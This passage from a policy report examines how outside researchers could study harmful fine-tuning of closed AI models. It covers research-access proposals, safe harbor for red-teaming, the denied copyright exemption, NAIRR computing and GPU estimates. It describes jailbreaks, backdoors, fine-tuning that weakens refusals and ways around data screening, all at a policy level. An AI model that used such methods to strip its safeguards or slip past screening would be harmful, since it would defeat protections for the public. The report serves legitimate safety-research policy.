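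Charnock and colleagues also cite a recommendation from the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. This is a sensible minimum, but it would give OpenAI less reason to offer evaluators fine-tuning after it closes its fine-tuning service to customers. The rule also doesn't cover damage from the developer's own later training, or what someone could do with stolen weights.

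For safeguards, the paper draws on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper and colleagues argued that developers could safely give auditors deeper access by combining technical, legal and physical measures. They wanted that access because prompting alone had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior).

### One request from start to finish

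No developer is known to offer a full research API of this kind, but the proposals are detailed enough to show how a request might work. For example, a university group might want to fine-tune a model on datasets that are 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% harmful, an experiment that data screening can stop before it is complete. With five runs at each level, the group would need 20 fine-tuned models.

The group's application names the snapshot, describes the datasets, and asks for supervised fine-tuning without data screening and for the models' unfiltered answers. It doesn't ask for activations, following Bucknall and Trager's rule that researchers should get only the access a project needs. The application also has to explain how the group will store the harmful data and answers.

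A review board then checks who the applicants are and whether their security is good enough, and weighs the value of the study against its risks. Bucknall and Trager suggest that this board be independent of the company's own research. The board might approve the three lower levels of harmful data first and delay the 50% runs until it has seen the results.

The developer trains the models on a system separate from its commercial service. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and only the group can query the tuned models, through temporary accounts. The usual data screening records which training files it would have blocked but lets them through. The group would learn how well the screening works without having its experiment stopped.

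Throughout the project, the developer logs who connects and what they do. The group also needs a log of the learning rate, the size of any adapter, and any safety examples the developer added. Without it, the group would face the same uncertainty as Fraser and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini.

The group sends the same 440 harmful requests to the original model and each tuned version, 9,240 requests in all. The developer returns every answer and marks whether its filters would have blocked it. The group can then report how often each model gives harmful answers, what share of them the filters catch, and how often harmful answers would reach a customer. An ordinary customer could measure only the last of these.

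Publication is harder to arrange. Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who receive sensitive information may not be able to publish everything that depends on it. Before training starts, the research group and the developer would therefore need to agree on what is confidential and how long the developer has to fix a problem. A reasonable agreement would let the developer remove dangerous details but not suppress an embarrassing result.

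After a fixed period for checking the results, the developer would close the accounts. It would also delete the tuned models, because some of them will answer almost any harmful request. But the developer would have to keep the original snapshot, and the group would have to keep its data and settings, so that another approved team could train the models again.

### Leaks, cost and misuse

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about leaks. Researchers can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and they may be able to approximate its weights if they have extensive access to its activations. Even a model's size can be sensitive if it gives competitors a target. People who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

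These risks come mainly with deeper access. For that access, Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and permissions limited to what each person needs. Evaluators could also do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices.

Another approach is to give researchers no direct access to the model. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a privacy technology group, in which auditors write code using mock parts of an AI system and then have it run remotely on the real one. For fine-tuning research, researchers could develop a custom loss on an open-weight model and send the code to the closed model's developer. This would protect the weights well, but it would be slow if the code failed or the results led to another experiment.

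Misuse is a more direct concern, because these experiments produce models with weakened refusals. A dishonest researcher could ask such a model for help with a cyberattack, and stolen notes could show others how to get past the data screening. Isolated training and temporary accounts limit how long anyone can use the tuned models, and logs make misuse easier to detect. Misuse would still be possible, but the developer could reduce the danger further by running the tests on the most hazardous subjects itself and reporting only the scores.

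Cost may be the hardest objection to answer, because the developer pays while the public gets much of the benefit. The developer would have to maintain a separate system, keep old models running and assign staff to review applications. Charnock and colleagues suggest using common standards to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. These measures would save time but wouldn't pay for the computing. Bucknall and Trager warn that the expense could strongly discourage developers unless they benefit from the research themselves. A company that still sells fine-tuning has an incentive to provide access, since the results could improve its product, but OpenAI will have much less of an incentive after January.

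### Who chooses the researchers

At present, the developer decides who gets access. It understands its own model, can judge some security risks better than an outsider, and can act quickly on what researchers find. OpenAI's collaboration with the team that fine-tuned GPT-4 in 2023 had these advantages.

But the developer also has an interest in the results. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that companies can favor research that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. OpenAI judges whether a proposal fits its research priorities, and Anthropic funds topics it considers high priority. Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators also favors people who already know someone at the company. None of this shows that either company has rejected a study for being critical, and outsiders could hardly tell if one had, because Anthropic doesn't explain its rejections.

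Selection can also affect research before anyone applies. One researcher at an academic lab told Bucknall and Trager that the lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Researchers who expect a company to refuse a study of its weakest safeguards may never propose it, so the study would not appear in any record of rejected applications.

An independent body could reduce this pressure. Besides a review board at each company, Bucknall and Trager consider a separate organization that would act as an intermediary between several developers and outside researchers. It could apply the same rules to all of them and publish its reasons for refusing a request. They also warn that cooperation among competitors might break antitrust law, and that the organization could strengthen the leading companies or make it harder for new ones to enter the field. It would still have to decide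 what counts as research and who deserves the deepest access.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent for researcher access. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen note that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used this provision to ask Microsoft for data about Copilot, its AI assistant. The provision doesn't cover training a model, so researchers would probably need a new law or an agreement with the developers to fine-tune closed models.

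An independent panel might not select researchers fairly either. EU law often defines researchers by their affiliation with a research organization, which Harrington and Vermeulen point out can exclude people at groups that also do advocacy. A panel might likewise prefer well-known universities or proposals with predictable results. Favoring predictable results would be a particular problem for research on harmful fine-tuning, because Evans's group discovered emergent misalignment while studying something else.

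A program could allow for such discoveries by giving some approved groups a fixed number of training runs without requiring them to specify every dataset in advance. The developer would still isolate the models and log their use, and the groups would need further approval to use especially dangerous data.

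## Safe harbor for researchers who test closed models

Most outsiders test closed models as ordinary customers, under terms that forbid much of what they want to test. A safe harbor is a commitment or rule that protects good-faith researchers from account bans, legal action or both. It could let a university group study harmful fine-tuning with less fear of losing its account or ending up in court. But it doesn't oblige a provider to offer fine-tuning or to accept the group's data.

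### What a researcher risks

A customer who uploads harmful training examples probably breaks the provider's usage policy, whatever the purpose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the provider can close the account or take legal action.

Some companies allowed testing in their terms, with conditions. In early 2024, Cohere's usage policy stated that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable", but customers had to report any harmful output immediately. Anthropic and Meta promised not to pursue good-faith security researchers, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. These terms may have changed since. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have required even members of their researcher programs to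 follow their ordinary usage policies. As of June 2026, OpenAI welcomes "the input of hackers acting in good faith" on its security page and invites reports of security flaws, though a model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning might not count as one.

The most likely penalty for researchers is losing their account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They openly describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors. He was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarized existing work, and Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning and kept his subscription fees.

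An account ban does more damage to a fine-tuning study than to a prompting study. Researchers who only send prompts can save the answers and might continue the study through a colleague's institution. A banned group that fine-tunes models loses access to every model it has trained through the service, including the harmless controls.

The fear of a ban also affects what people study. Longpre's group report, based on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that researchers may choose milder tests over more dangerous ones or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They note that this sample leaves out people who were put off the research altogether, so it can't show how common the problem is.

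Lawsuits are a more remote risk. A provider could sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Companies have used that law against security researchers. In February 2024, OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking its models when it sought to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit. The accusation shows that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as hacking, but university researchers aren't normally suing the developer, as the *Times* was.

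Criminal charges are even less likely. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't bind companies. It also concerns security flaws, so it's unclear whether it covers a study of model refusals.

### The 2024 proposal

Four of the paper's authors had helped fine-tune closed models in 2023. Yi Zeng, Ruoxi Jia and Peter Henderson worked on the study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Daniel Kang on the study of GPT-4. They and their co-authors asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments, one legal and one technical.

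Under the legal commitment, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for disclosing flaws. It treats their testing as authorized under the CFAA, doesn't claim that they circumvented copyright protections, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the work. If somebody else sues them, it makes known that they acted in good faith. A company can't promise immunity from prosecution, and in some places generating certain material, especially images and video, is a crime whatever the reason.

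The technical commitment is needed because a company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account. Under this commitment, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would not restrict a study merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would also offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

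In return, researchers would test only the systems the provider has placed in scope, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That period suits a gap in data screening, which the provider might close in time, but it suits a finding like the Alpaca result less well, because nobody has a quick fix for refusals that weaken after training on harmless data.

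The proposal covers investigation of an AI system's behavior, including behavior that the usage policy forbids. Fine-tuning research goes further because the researcher creates a modified model and then investigates it. Longpre and colleagues cite the 2023 fine-tuning studies as examples of valuable outside research, so they presumably meant to protect such work. But a company could adopt their wording and still exclude its fine-tuning service.

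To separate researchers from criminals, they suggest either letting universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance or reviewing suspensions afterwards. Their detailed sketch combines registration with appeals:

1. The researchers register their names, affiliations, API key, timeline and the sensitive topics they plan to test.
2. If the provider's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. Without one, the company can suspend the account.
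3. With one, staff check that the institution is recognized, that the violations match the registered plan, and that the researchers have followed the disclosure rules.
4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the project's supervisor.
5. The researchers can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues reply that a later review would deny protection to anyone who ignored the disclosure rules or broke the law, so malicious use would carry the same penalties as before. They also acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Their reply is more convincing for prompting than for fine-tuning, where a model with weakened refusals may already exist by the time anyone reviews the case. Registration before training therefore seems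 to suit fine-tuning research better than an appeal alone.

The paper also reviewed the policies of seven companies. The table shows what Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024.

| Company | Legal protection for testing | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave users some reason for enforcement | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
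| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but its policy allowed adversarial tests | No | No | No |

No company offered all four, and only Inflection offered both a reason for suspending an account and a way to appeal. Researchers who don't know why their account was suspended will struggle to write a persuasive appeal.

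### The open letter and what followed

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter released alongside the paper in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Both documents called for legal protection. The letter also asked companies to have independent reviewers assess researchers' applications for access, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). Independent review would protect researchers who follow the rules from suspension and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

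OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor in late January 2024 beyond security research to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies had come to full legal protection, but could not tell which activities it covered. They emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy exempted research and received no answer.

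In a June 2024 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, some of the same authors wrote that few companies gave safety researchers concrete protection. Leading AI companies had already promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

The most detailed industry terms since then come from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and other programs for reporting flaws to companies. On 20 January 2026 it launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The terms apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

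HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also protects tests of unintended outputs and of ways around a model's safety measures, which earlier safe harbors often left out. Under its terms, a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne says the new terms draw on several recommendations, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

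These terms fix the problem Longpre's group found in Anthropic's and Meta's policies, which made the company the only judge. But adopting the terms doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing, so a fine-tuning API may stay out of scope. HackerOne also doesn't say that a company must restore a suspended account, although an exemption from the terms of service would give the researcher a good argument for restoring it.

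It is also unclear which AI developers have adopted the new safe harbor. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any adopters in its announcement.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Supporters of AI research also sought protection from the government. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress worried that this would block lawful uses, so it let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses during the next three years, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

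In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and others asked for it to also cover research on all kinds of harmful outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out both sides' arguments and the Register's reasoning.

A group of academics, including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre from the safe-harbor paper, filed a comment in support. They described platforms that filtered prompts, suspended accounts, changed models without documentation and withdrew access to token probabilities. They argued that their research was fair use because it produced information about a model without copying it for its own sake. They wrote that the risk of losing an account could deter researchers by itself, and that possible liability under section 1201 added to the deterrent. They also mentioned fine-tuning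 as a way to bypass a model's safeguards, citing the study by Qi and colleagues.

Opponents of the exemption included an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They objected that the exemption was broad enough to cover a Blu-ray player with AI features, and that its supporters hadn't shown which technical measures they needed to circumvent. In their view, the real obstacle was the platforms' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive. They also argued that Congress and regulators should settle such questions while the technology was still new.

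The Register recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed that advice. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful, but agreed with the opponents that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it.

She reasoned that a banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with valid credentials, which most district courts have held isn't circumvention. A limit on how fast a customer can send requests doesn't lock anyone out of a work. In her view, filters and refusal training don't control access in the legal sense either, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through and the model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other.

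She wrote only a few sentences about fine-tuning, but they help researchers. She said a section 1201 claim based on fine-tuning "would encounter several challenges". Safety training is unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because Qi and colleagues had shown, in one of the first published findings from a closed model, that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally degrade it.

The Register also found no concrete example of a study that section 1201 had deterred. Gelei Deng and colleagues had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. The Register accepted this as some evidence that account controls hamper research, but nothing suggested that Deng's team would have bypassed those controls if the law had allowed it. She also feared that an unnecessary exemption might imply that similar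 research without one was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, supported the exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but thought that a prompt designed to extract a model's hidden system prompt could count as circumvention. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them.

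When the Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research, the Office's Suzy Wilson said this was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Researchers gained no immunity, but they can cite the Office's analysis, which makes a section 1201 claim look weak, though a court could disagree with it.

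The Register suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited supporters of the exemption to return with evidence that section 1201 itself was causing harm. The exemptions adopted in 2024 last until October 2027. On the previous timetable, the Copyright Office would start the next proceeding around June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research.

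### A suspended university group

Suppose a university group wants to know how a few harmful examples affect a closed model. It uploads a file of 100 training examples, 10 of them harmful, to a fine-tuning API from an ordinary account. The provider screens the data, rejects the file, and suspends the account the next day. The group loses access to five control models it had already trained on harmless data, and a colleague's unrelated project stops because it used the same account.

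| Protection | What it does for the group | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Makes a federal hacking charge even less likely | Whether weakened refusals count as a security flaw |
| Copyright Office's reasoning | Helps the group answer a section 1201 claim | Whether a court would agree |
| A company's legal safe harbor | Prevents a lawsuit by the provider if the group followed the rules | Whether the rules cover fine-tuning |
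| HackerOne's AI terms | Prevents a lawsuit and relaxes some terms of service | Whether the provider has adopted them and put the API in scope |
| A technical safe harbor | Gives the group an appeal and a route back to its account | Whether any provider offers one for fine-tuning |

Only a technical safe harbor directly addresses what has happened to this group. The others protect it from lawsuits or criminal charges it will probably never face, though university lawyers may want that protection before they approve the study.

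Under the scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketched, a group that had registered in advance its plan to upload 10 harmful examples could show that the file matched the plan. The provider might then leave the account active, or might suspend it but restore it within days after calling the supervisor. A group that hadn't registered would have to rely on the provider's goodwill.

Opening a second account would be a mistake, because it would probably break the provider's terms again and make the group's claim of good faith harder to believe. The Register concluded that opening one doesn't violate section 1201, but added that she wasn't approving of it.

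Even a successful appeal can come too late. If OpenAI suspended the group on 5 January 2027 and restored its account 30 days later, on 4 February, the group could not train new models because OpenAI will have stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs by then. If the control models were versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI will have shut those down too, leaving the group with no models to study. For work on a model near retirement, a useful safe harbor would need a faster appeal or a promise to keep the group's models available until the decision.

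At a provider that still offers fine-tuning, the group whose account was restored could upload its file again, and data screening could reject it again. The rejection would not break any promise in the 2024 proposal, which protects researchers from punishment for testing a system but lets the company decide what data it will train on. The group would still need the provider's specific permission to get the 10 harmful examples through screening.

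## Public computing: the NAIRR pilot

Researchers who fall back on open-weight models need hardware to train them, and most have little. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs) at a time, and 85% had no cloud computing budget. The main public remedy in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which allots computing, data and model credits to researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now turning it into a permanent service.

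### From pilot to permanent service

A 2020 law told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible. The task force finished in April 2023. The pilot began nine months later, meeting a requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, as MeriTalk reported. It has continued since the change of administration. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners. Most of the agencies contribute data or expertise, though the Department of Energy also provides supercomputer time.

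In September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects in the pilot. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900, which includes educators as well as research teams.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). Instead, NSF invited bids for an operations center, and on 1 September 2026 it announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a national portal, coordinate the organizations that supply resources, and train and support users. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the award pays for GPUs, so the supply of computing still depends on other federal awards and on what companies choose to give.

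NAIRR also lacks full legal authorization. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) criticized Congress for neither fully authorizing nor funding it. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law, and the House Science Committee approved that bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. A separate bipartisan draft, reported by Roll Call (2026), would do the same but is more contentious because it would also override many state AI laws. Neither is known to have become law.

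### Who can apply, and how projects are chosen

Applicants must work through an eligible organization in the United States, such as a university, a nonprofit, a government agency, or a small business with a federal grant. Most resources don't require US citizenship. Applicants need an institutional email address, so researchers without an institution can't apply.

A full request is three pages long. According to Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, at least two reviewers assess each request in a roughly monthly cycle, a committee matches successful projects to resources, and applicants hear within three months. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, and the project then has up to a year to use its allocation. A group that applied on 15 December 2026 might therefore start in early April. Small trials have a faster route, with a decision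 within two weeks and up to three months' use of a single resource.

Reviewers consider whether the method is sound and whether the team is ready to start and has justified the amount it requests. The 2024 call, which is still on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, listed AI safety among its subjects. The current wording is "interpretability, security and trust", which should still cover a study of why refusals fail.

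Every resource provider, including companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposal hidden from the other providers. A group planning to show that a company's open-weight model easily loses its safeguards could use this option to avoid alerting the company early, although NAIRR later publishes each project's title and abstract.

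NAIRR pilot projects must also make their products openly available, which is reasonable for a medical model but dangerous for one trained to answer harmful requests. A careful group would ask before starting whether it can publish its measurements and code but withhold the tuned weights.

An award doesn't pay salaries, because the pilot supplies only resources and applicants are expected to have research funding already, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Researchers may also be unable to use an award right away. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access programs, including NAIRR, and found that eight or nine did not make clear that researchers could use an award as intended without further action by their institution. That count comes from two AI-assisted readings that agreed poorly on individual programs, and unclear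 terms don't prove that there was a delay. Lavinda's own university required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after she requested one, she had received only an automated ticket. A request to train a model on harmful examples would probably raise more questions than hers did.

### What the companies contributed

NSF's list of partners shows what each one promised during the pilot. The table covers those with the most bearing on fine-tuning.

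| Partner | Contribution | Use for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions | None mentioned |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers on climate projects | None mentioned |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, with access to OpenAI's models | None mentioned |
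| Google | Notebook licenses, datasets, and help with competitions and red teaming | None mentioned |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | Training and "customizable" models, with no closed model named |
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | GPU time for open-weight models |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | GPU time for open-weight models |
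| Hugging Face | 100 computing grants | Fine-tuning on its own platform |

No contribution to the pilot is known to have included fine-tuning of a closed model. Dahan and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic under "Inference/Model Services", where inference means running a finished model. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) rate as excellent a sample request for $16,000 of GPT-4o credits. That is far more than OpenAI's own research grants offer, but the credits are for answering questions from visitors to a website.

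Microsoft is the most likely exception, since its cloud sells fine-tuning of some OpenAI models and a general credit might have paid for it. Microsoft describes access to those models but doesn't say whether the credits cover fine-tuning. Its most recent call for proposals under NAIRR had closed by March 2026. Amazon's credits might also have paid for fine-tuning the one old Claude model it lets customers tune, but in January 2026 the pilot had Amazon, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's cloud service "on pause".

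The question will soon have no practical importance for OpenAI's own service, because a NAIRR proposal submitted in December could easily still be under review when the service stops accepting new jobs.

### What the pilot has funded

No NAIRR award for research on harmful fine-tuning is known, but the pilot has more than 800 projects, and one may well exist under a title that doesn't reveal it. Several awards support closely related research.

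The project closest to research on harmful fine-tuning is from the first round, in May 2024, when Xiali Hei and Md Imran Hossen of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette received an allocation to investigate security problems in instruction-tuned models that write code. The university's *Congratulations to Dr. Xiali Hei and her post-doc fellow Md Imran Hossen* (2024) says the project looks for vulnerabilities that such models introduce. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, so the project overlaps with research on the accidental damage fine-tuning can cause, though it is concerned more with insecure software than with models that stop refusing harmful requests. A team at NYU Tandon received support to customize models that interpret images and text to follow safety rules, for uses such as self-driving vehicles.

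Other projects fine-tune models for a practical purpose. Florida State University's *School Researchers Secure National AI Infrastructure Award to Advance Patient–Clinician Communication* reports that the university's researchers are training open models to help patients understand laboratory results. If the researchers tested how often their models refused harmful requests before and after training, they could realistically measure the effects of harmless fine-tuning with little extra work.

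### How much hardware the experiments need

Memory sets the minimum number of GPUs. A common rule of thumb for training every weight is 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which training should move it), 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with N parameters therefore needs

M = 16 × N bytes

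At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 TB of memory. A common type of data-center GPU has 80 GB, so the model would fill 14 of them.

Adapters need far less, because the frozen weights take only 2 bytes each at 16-bit precision:

| Parameters | Full training | GPUs of 80 GB | Frozen weights alone | GPUs of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
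| 70 billion | 1.12 TB | 14 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 200 | 2 TB | 25 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out the memory for activations, and the last two columns also leave out the adapter. If the adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model has 1% as many parameters as the model, it needs 0.7 billion × 16 bytes, or 11.2 GB. That brings the total to 151.2 GB and leaves less than 9 GB for activations on two 80 GB GPUs, so a third or fourth GPU would be sensible. Microsoft's offer to NAIRR researchers included machines with four 80 GB GPUs, which would be enough for this job but not for full training of the same model.

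NAIRR awards computing in GPU-hours, so an allocation runs out sooner when a project uses more GPUs. The average award is not known. Nussbaum (2026) reports in *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant* that a team at Florida Atlantic University received 10,000 hours on H100 GPUs at Purdue University for a project on making models more robust. The University of Utah describes an award of 20,000 hours on an Illinois system for work on compressing models. Another of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests is for 50,000 hours. The table uses the smallest of these figures and allows some memory for activations.

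| Experiment | GPUs in use | How long 10,000 GPU-hours would last |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, adapter | 4 | 104 days |
| 70 billion parameters, full training | 16 | 26 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, adapter | 32 | 13 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, full training | 240 | 42 hours |

The job in the last row is unrealistic on most of the available systems. Purdue's system has 80 H100s, which is too few to run it. The job would fit on DeltaAI in Illinois, which has 456 GPUs, but it would take up more than half of a machine that many other projects share.

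Adapter training, by contrast, would fit within the Florida allocation. If one run on a 70-billion-parameter model, including testing, occupies four GPUs for six hours, it uses 24 GPU-hours. Twenty tuned models, enough for four levels of harmful data with five runs each, would use 480 GPU-hours, less than 5% of the allocation. A search of 40 configurations, like the one by Hossain and colleagues, would take 960 GPU-hours, so the allocation could cover ten such searches. At the price Egler's team paid OpenAI, those ten searches would cost $48,000.

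With public computing, cost is much less of a reason for university groups to keep studying 8-billion-parameter models. They could also train all of a model's weights, which the Tinker service doesn't allow.

Research groups may find experience harder to get than GPU-hours. Training a trillion-parameter model requires splitting it across several machines, and NAIRR's reviewers look for evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale. A group that has only trained small models can gain experience through the short trial route, or start with a 70-billion-parameter model and apply again.

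Large universities are probably better placed to do this. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. They also note that the NSF award behind ACCESS, an older program that allots time on many of the same machines, ends in 2027.

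### Other public resources

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and alter their activations remotely. Researchers can use it to study how a model represents harmful requests without having the hardware needed to load the model. Britain's AI Research Resource gives UK researchers time on supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, where they can train open-weight models much as NAIRR's users do.

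### Why computing time can't open a closed model

None of these resources changes who may train GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Researchers can't use GPU-hours to train these models without the weights, and they can spend credits only on services the developer sells.

NAIRR does provide peer review by people who don't work for the developer, which the companies' own programs lack. In its Deep Partnerships track, a company collaborates closely on selected projects and can offer resources that aren't in the general catalog. A developer could use that track to let a few reviewed groups fine-tune a current closed model on isolated servers. NSF would not have to build anything new, but it can't compel a company to take part, and no partner is known to have made such an offer.
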